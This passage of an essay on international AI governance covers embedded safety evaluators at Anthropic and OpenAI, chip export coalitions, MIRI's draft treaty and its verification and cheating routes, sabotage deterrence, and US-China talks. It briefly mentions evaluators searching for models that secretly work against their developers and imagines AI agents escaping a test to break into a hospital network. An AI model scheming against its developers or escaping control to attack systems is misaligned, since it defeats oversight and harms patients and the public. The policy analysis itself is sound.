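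Anthropic compares METR's employee-level access to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The access is comparable, but METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and can only publish its findings, whereas a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change.

OpenAI has kept its pledge only in part. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their tasks are narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

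- METR will examine one training run and will also test OpenAI's monitoring. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, points to a footnote in which the company concedes that the work is less extensive than METR had proposed.
- Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
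- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

Safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to its employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

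*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of Apollo's terms. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something and explain how any deletions affect its conclusions. These protections are useful because readers will at least know where the gaps are. But the assessors still depend on employees who are willing to talk, and in October OpenAI dismissed three staff members. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were dismissed for communicating with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

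Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. The accord requires only some independent outside evaluator, so OpenAI can plausibly claim to have kept it. A company that has made both a strict promise and a loose one can cite the loose one when it has kept only that.

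### What restraint costs

A company can keep many of these promises without falling behind. Evaluators cost money and may embarrass the company, but it can go on training while they work. A pause in training, however, can erase a company's lead. If a developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival and the rival doesn't pause too, a two-week pause cuts the lead to about eleven weeks, and a four-month pause leaves the developer a month behind.

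OpenAI's August pause put the company at little disadvantage, and it released its flagship soon afterwards. The September pause is better evidence that a developer will accept a real disadvantage for safety, because OpenAI gave no date for its end. Even so, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably hurt OpenAI less than shelving GPT-6 Astra would have, since the company already had a new model to sell. Anthropic's old pledge was the clearest promise to fall behind competitors for the sake of safety, but the company withdrew it before having to keep or break it. So there is still no clear case of a developer falling behind a rival because it kept a safety promise.

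Amodei's essay divides the work similarly. It calls for evaluators, a coordinated pace across the industry, and cooperation between countries, but Anthropic committed to act alone only on the evaluators. One would expect this from a developer that would slow down if it had assurance that the others would too. But a developer with no intention of slowing down could safely make the same offer if it expected the others to refuse.

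One way to tell them apart is to see whether they take the easy steps that would let others trust them. Giving METR access is one such step, and METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR could be the honest observer that the two countries with garrisons needed, but only if it saw enough of both companies to notice either one racing ahead. At OpenAI it has access to a single training run and some of the monitoring, so it could not assure Anthropic that OpenAI was holding back elsewhere.

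## Could states agree on safety duties for every frontier developer and make them hold?

METR's work at Anthropic and OpenAI gives neither company any assurance about DeepSeek. But each government has authority over the developers on its own territory, so if every government with a frontier developer imposed the same minimum standard, it would cover them all without a world government. The Montreal Protocol worked this way. After the United States ratified it, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to ban ozone-depleting chemicals, which made the international duty binding on American companies under American law.

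The governments would still need a reason to comply with the agreement. The main proposals would have them exclude those that do not comply, inspect one another, or threaten to sabotage a rival's project.

### Withholding chips from outsiders

A few states could start a coalition by agreeing on a minimum standard. For example, developers might have to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. Each member would write the standard into its own law. The members would then refuse to sell chips, rent computing power or open their markets to developers that ignore the standard and to states that do not enforce it. An outsider could gain access by adopting the standard and letting the members check that it complies.

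This could work because very few companies can make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms, two South Korean and one American, make the fast memory that AI chips need. Four governments could therefore cut off the chip supply of a developer almost anywhere. Koopmanschap and Barten also think a factory for frontier chips is still too large and complex for anyone to build in secret.

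The United States already withholds chips from China. On 16 November 2026 it announced that advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil would need a licence, so that Chinese firms could not use them in data centres there. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt. But these controls have no safety condition, so a Chinese developer that ran every test Washington wanted would get no more chips than one that ran none. By contrast, countries outside the Montreal Protocol could escape its trade ban by joining, which gave them a reason to comply.

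In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest how the controls could become conditional. If buyers could prove what they were using their chips for, the United States could check for dangerous uses instead of banning sales to whole countries, and its companies would sell more.

The main objection is that the most important outsider would be China, which can retaliate and may be able to manage without the coalition. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count that attributes at least 1.12 million AI chips to China. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule, and mentions renewed controls on rare earths as one possibility. A long embargo would also encourage China to build its own supply chain, whose chips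 outsiders could not track.

An embargo without conditions also confirms Chinese officials' suspicions about American proposals to limit AI. When the two governments met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally saw any American proposal for limits as "a trap".

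Rawls and Buchanan were writing about how governments treat people, so the comparison with chips is only an analogy. A chip coalition resembles Rawls's well-ordered peoples when they deny an outlaw state the benefits of cooperation, but an authoritarian state could belong to the coalition because members would only have to supervise their developers. The coalition is closer to Buchanan's conditional recognition, because outsiders would get something valuable by meeting a known condition. Chips have some advantages over recognition, since the coalition could withhold them gradually, and from long-established states, without exposing anyone to invasion. However, a large country may eventually learn to make its own chips, while recognition has to come from other states.

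### What a treaty could check

If China is too strong to exclude, the alternative is to make it a founding member. An early proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), set out a moratorium on dangerous AI development, partly based on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have since written a much more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI is a nonprofit that expects superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with today's methods.

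MIRI's draft treaty would prevent superintelligence for as long as necessary, possibly decades, which is far more than a minimum standard. But a milder treaty could use many of the same checks. Baker and colleagues point out that most verification work is the same whatever the rule, because inspectors have to establish which models, data and code a developer used before they can run any tests.

The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, which is less than DeepSeek used for its V3 model in 2024. Runs of more than 10²² operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The draft uses computing power as a proxy for danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that a treaty would ideally ban dangerous development directly, but people do not understand the dangers well enough to write such a rule.

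Counting chips is easier than assessing dangers. Under the draft, any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must move to a declared facility within 120 days. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations. At that speed they would need about two years to reach 10²⁴, so a single small cluster would be of little use to anyone trying to cheat.

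A treaty could combine several kinds of check, each with its own weaknesses.

| What a state promises | How others could check | How it could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| To declare its large data centres | Satellite images, power use, visits | Spread chips over small sites in ordinary buildings |
| To account for its chips | Tracking from factory to data centre; registers and sales records | Hide chips it bought before the treaty, or divert them in transit |
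| To keep training runs below a limit | Inspectors, cameras, power and network sensors; repeating part of the declared work | Tamper with the sensors, or disguise training as ordinary use of a model |
| To test models before release | Outside evaluators with access to the models | Submit one model for testing and release another |
| To stop banned research | Interviews, whistleblowers, resident auditors | Give the work to a few loyal researchers |

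Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Chips could record their own activity, devices attached to cables could intercept the data that chips exchange, and sensors could measure power use. The other three layers are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spies. In principle any one layer could be enough, so a state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat all of them.

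However, Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round the technical layers until there has been substantial research and testing. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A country that imprisons whistleblowers would be hard to check this way, so MIRI's draft offers whistleblowers and their families asylum.

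The United States and China may also not trust the same outside evaluators. China would be unlikely to accept an American nonprofit's assessment of OpenAI, or to let the nonprofit's staff read DeepSeek's internal messages. Under MIRI's draft, both countries would therefore supply auditors to selected high-risk organisations. In a milder treaty, they could run agreed tests on each other's models, using computers that both had inspected and neither could secretly copy from.

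A treaty on chips would also have to reach Taiwan, which most states do not recognise. Scher and colleagues mention a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by its principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. An entity can therefore accept a duty, and checks on its compliance, without the recognition that Buchanan's sanction withholds.

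### What a treaty could miss

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and concluded that the agreements would fail first because of hidden chips. They argue that inspectors can control a facility they know about, if necessary by cutting its power, and that new chips can be traced because few factories make them. Chips bought years ago are much harder to find. The research organisation Epoch AI has located only about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It searched for large sites using public sources, so intelligence agencies could surely do better. But at least several hundred thousand chips have no known owner.

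Satellites can reliably find facilities that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Suppose a state hides a facility just below that size. An H100 can perform up to 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If the chips run at 40 per cent of full speed, the facility performs

10,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.

It would pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three days. Reaching 10²⁶, California's threshold for a frontier developer, would take nearly ten months. A treaty that restricted only the largest runs would therefore give other states much longer to catch a cheat.

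This advantage shrinks as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After four years at that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴, and the hidden facility could train it in under four days.

MIRI's draft therefore bans research that would make training more efficient. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think this ban is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, and states could interview them and monitor their jobs. This is probably the hardest part of the draft to accept, because it would let governments watch scientists for what they might discover, and an authoritarian government could easily use the same powers against its critics.

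Hidden chips are the biggest problem when a treaty begins. If inspectors track every new chip from then on, a cheat can only use chips made before the treaty. But the longer governments wait to start one, the more untracked chips there will be, and the fewer a cheat will need.

### When a party breaks the treaty

Suppose MIRI's draft treaty is in force and the United States suspects that China is training a banned model at a remote site. China has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the United States is not satisfied, it can ask the treaty's Executive Council for an inspection, and China must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's decision. If the Council finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes.

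However, the Council initially has only two members, the United States and China, and must act by consensus. China could therefore block both the inspection and any finding against itself. Baker and colleagues note that states can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as they do with nuclear weapons, but the United States would be drawing that conclusion alone. Since the United States could also block findings against itself, the two countries that matter most would be the only ones without the official judge Hart thought so important.

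The draft partly makes up for this by letting a state act on its own. A state with credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence may take necessary and proportionate protective actions, normally after trying sanctions and the Security Council. It must publicly explain what it is attacking and what would make it stop. The other parties agree not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. This is close to Locke's state of nature and has the same weakness, because the state that decides whether a strike is necessary may be the one that would gain most from destroying a rival's data centres.

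A state leaving the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice, hand over or disable its larger groups of chips, and remain subject to protective actions afterwards. States that never joined could face the same actions. Scher and colleagues base these actions on the right of self-defence because they believe superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. They concede that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

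### Deterrence by sabotage

If the treaty ultimately depends on threats, perhaps rivals could rely on them from the start. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed something like this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that major powers may soon be in a situation they call "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

A state that sees a rival trying to dominate the world through AI would first spy on the project. It could then sabotage the project secretly, attack it openly with cyber weapons and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Since AI projects are vulnerable to all of this, no state could count on completing a bid for dominance, so none would have much reason to start one. The three men say they are describing a form of deterrence that avoids conflict if states maintain it carefully, and deny that they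 are advocating attacks.

Deterrence has the great advantage that rivals don't have to sign anything, trust each other or agree on a standard, and they already have many of the necessary weapons. But it sets no standards for how ordinary developers should test models or when they should report incidents. A threat also doesn't create a duty by itself, as in Hart's example of the gunman.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also considers deterrence promising, since both sides would have to slow down, but it warns that threats could lead to military escalation. If AI projects became highly resistant to sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Deterrence therefore conflicts with other safety measures, because defences that protect a model's weights from criminals also block the milder kinds of sabotage that make deterrence less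 dangerous. The paper also doubts that deterrence could do more than slow AI progress for a while.

Deterrence also requires a state to know when its rival is getting close. Hidden chips are as much a problem here as for a treaty, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether a visible data centre is training a powerful successor or answering customers' questions. If a company used AI to improve its own AI, the decisive advance might happen inside buildings that everyone already knew about. Mistakes would also be much more dangerous than in the fishery, since a false alarm could lead to an attack. Because training runs sometimes fail for ordinary reasons, a government might also retaliate for sabotage that never happened.

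A peace of this kind would be a *modus vivendi* in Rawls's sense, lasting only as long as both sides remained vulnerable. States that constantly probe each other's data centres for weaknesses are unlikely to develop the trust that Rawls hoped would grow out of a truce.

### Why a decisive lead is so tempting

All of these arrangements have to overcome the incentive to win the AI race, because a state that expects a permanent lead has little to fear from losing later cooperation.

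Suppose two states can each hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 50 and the other gets 0. Because the loser cannot retaliate later, we can treat this as a single round, and each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. If racing alone were worth less than 3, this would be an assurance problem, in which each state does better by holding back if the other does too.

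The danger of the technology could bring this about. Let *c* be the chance that a state racing alone causes a catastrophe that costs it 100. Racing alone then brings on average

50(1 − *c*) − 100*c* = 50 − 150*c*,

which is less than 3 if *c* is above about 31 per cent. At that point each state would rather hold back if the other does, though it may still race if it expects the other to, because holding back alone would not protect it from the other's catastrophe.

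A good chance of being caught in time could have the same effect. Let *s* be the chance that the other state discovers the project and stops it early, leaving the racer with 1. If there is no danger of catastrophe, racing alone brings 50(1 − *s*) + *s*, or 50 − 49*s*. This is less than 3 only if *s* is above about 96 per cent, which would be very hard to achieve when inspectors cannot find all the chips.

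The two work much better together. If *c* is 30 per cent, racing alone is worth only 5 before anyone interferes. If stopping the project early also prevents the catastrophe, racing alone is worth 5(1 − *s*) + *s*, or 5 − 4*s*. The other state then needs only a slightly better than even chance of stopping the project.

These numbers are invented, but they suggest that what governments believe about the danger matters as much as how well they can inspect each other. Scher and colleagues think the temptation to cheat is an illusion because everyone loses a race to superintelligence. A government that agrees can accept imperfect inspections, but one that thinks its own developers are careful and its rival's are reckless will put *c* close to zero for itself and still want to win the race.

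A treaty can also make holding back more attractive. Under MIRI's draft, members may keep using AI chips for existing services under supervision, while states outside the treaty lose access to the chips.

A frightening event may change governments' minds about the danger. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated more after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The Los Angeles Times reports a similar but much milder response in 2026, when shared alarm over the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos led to quiet discussions between Washington and Beijing.

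### What Washington and Beijing could both accept

The rules would have to be neutral, because neither the American nor the Chinese government will accept rules that seem to belong to the other side. Under MIRI's draft, the United States would give up its lead, as Scher and colleagues admit. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI ("SI", for superintelligence, is his administration's name for AI in general). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that China wants the United Nations to have a central role. A rule about political content would also divide them, since Chinese law already restricts what developers' models may produce.

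Rules against dangers that neither government wants have a better chance:

- **Human control of weapons.** In November 2024 the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, according to the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.
- **Keeping dangerous models from terrorists and criminals.** Bessent gave this as a particular aim in May 2026, TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports. It would support duties to test models for help with biological weapons and to protect their weights from theft.
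- **Warnings about accidents.** Neither government wants to mistake an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack.

As with torture, the two sides can agree on the words and still disagree about what they mean. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", which leaves open what counts as major. China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control". According to VOA, no written statement after the meeting included the agreement. The agreement would also be very hard to verify, because satellites cannot show whether an officer considered a machine's advice or simply approved it.

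Keeping models from terrorists is a better basis for duties on developers, but each state needs assurance that the others are doing it too. Baker and colleagues point out that one country's caution may do little good if another is careless. If American companies protect a model that could help make a pathogen and a Chinese company releases the weights of a similar one, a terrorist will use the Chinese model. The American companies would have taken on the burden of protecting theirs without making anyone much safer.

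### Where the dialogue stands

The US and Chinese governments agreed in May 2026 to start talks on AI. They held the first round in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After Xi visited Washington that month, the White House announced a channel for warnings about serious incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet again by November. It was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

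In November Bessent said the work had begun. He expected the two countries to exchange ideas on testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). In its account of the Shenzhen meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times reported no major breakthrough. Press reports up to late November gave no results from the round due that month. The leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

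The dialogue has so far placed no duty on any developer. Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that even the incident channel would first require both governments to make their major AI companies report serious incidents at home. The governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other. In the United States, only individual states so far require companies to report such incidents.

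Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) predicts that the chip controls, an unfinished tariff deal and changes in American politics will strain the relationship further.

A warning channel would still be worth having. Suppose an American company's agents escape during a test and break into a hospital network in Shanghai. If Washington calls within an hour, explains what happened and helps stop the agents, Beijing has some reason to treat the attack as an accident. If Beijing discovers the attack on its own, it may see the first stage of the sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe. The call could keep one developer's mistake from starting a conflict between governments, though it would not punish the company.

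### Who has to build the missing institution?

Ronzoni and Valentini defended a duty to help create missing institutions. This duty is less vague for frontier AI than for global justice, because only a few governments control the leading developers and the supply of chips. If the United States and China do nothing, they cannot plausibly claim that someone else should have acted first.

Either government could also act without waiting for the other, by requiring its developers to report incidents, counting the chips on its territory and funding research into verification. These steps would improve its safety even if no treaty followed, and would make a treaty easier to check. Baker and colleagues suggest testing verification devices in pilot programmes with companies. Such tests would hardly reduce a country's lead, so fear of falling behind is a poor reason not to run them.

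The new institution could be something less than a world government. In MIRI's draft, a technical body would keep the register of chips, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. It would have considerable power over research, but much less than the unified regime Rawls feared. The draft's political structure is harder to defend, because a council of two would set limits for nearly two hundred states. Most of those states would have no vote and could be attacked if they refused to comply, and Kant would have objected to forcing them.

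Valentini distinguishes between stopping a grave harm and settling a fair division, though she did not apply this distinction to AI. The United States and China might be justified in stopping a reckless project in a third country if it truly endangered everyone, but that would not entitle them to decide by themselves how much computing power Brazil or India may have.
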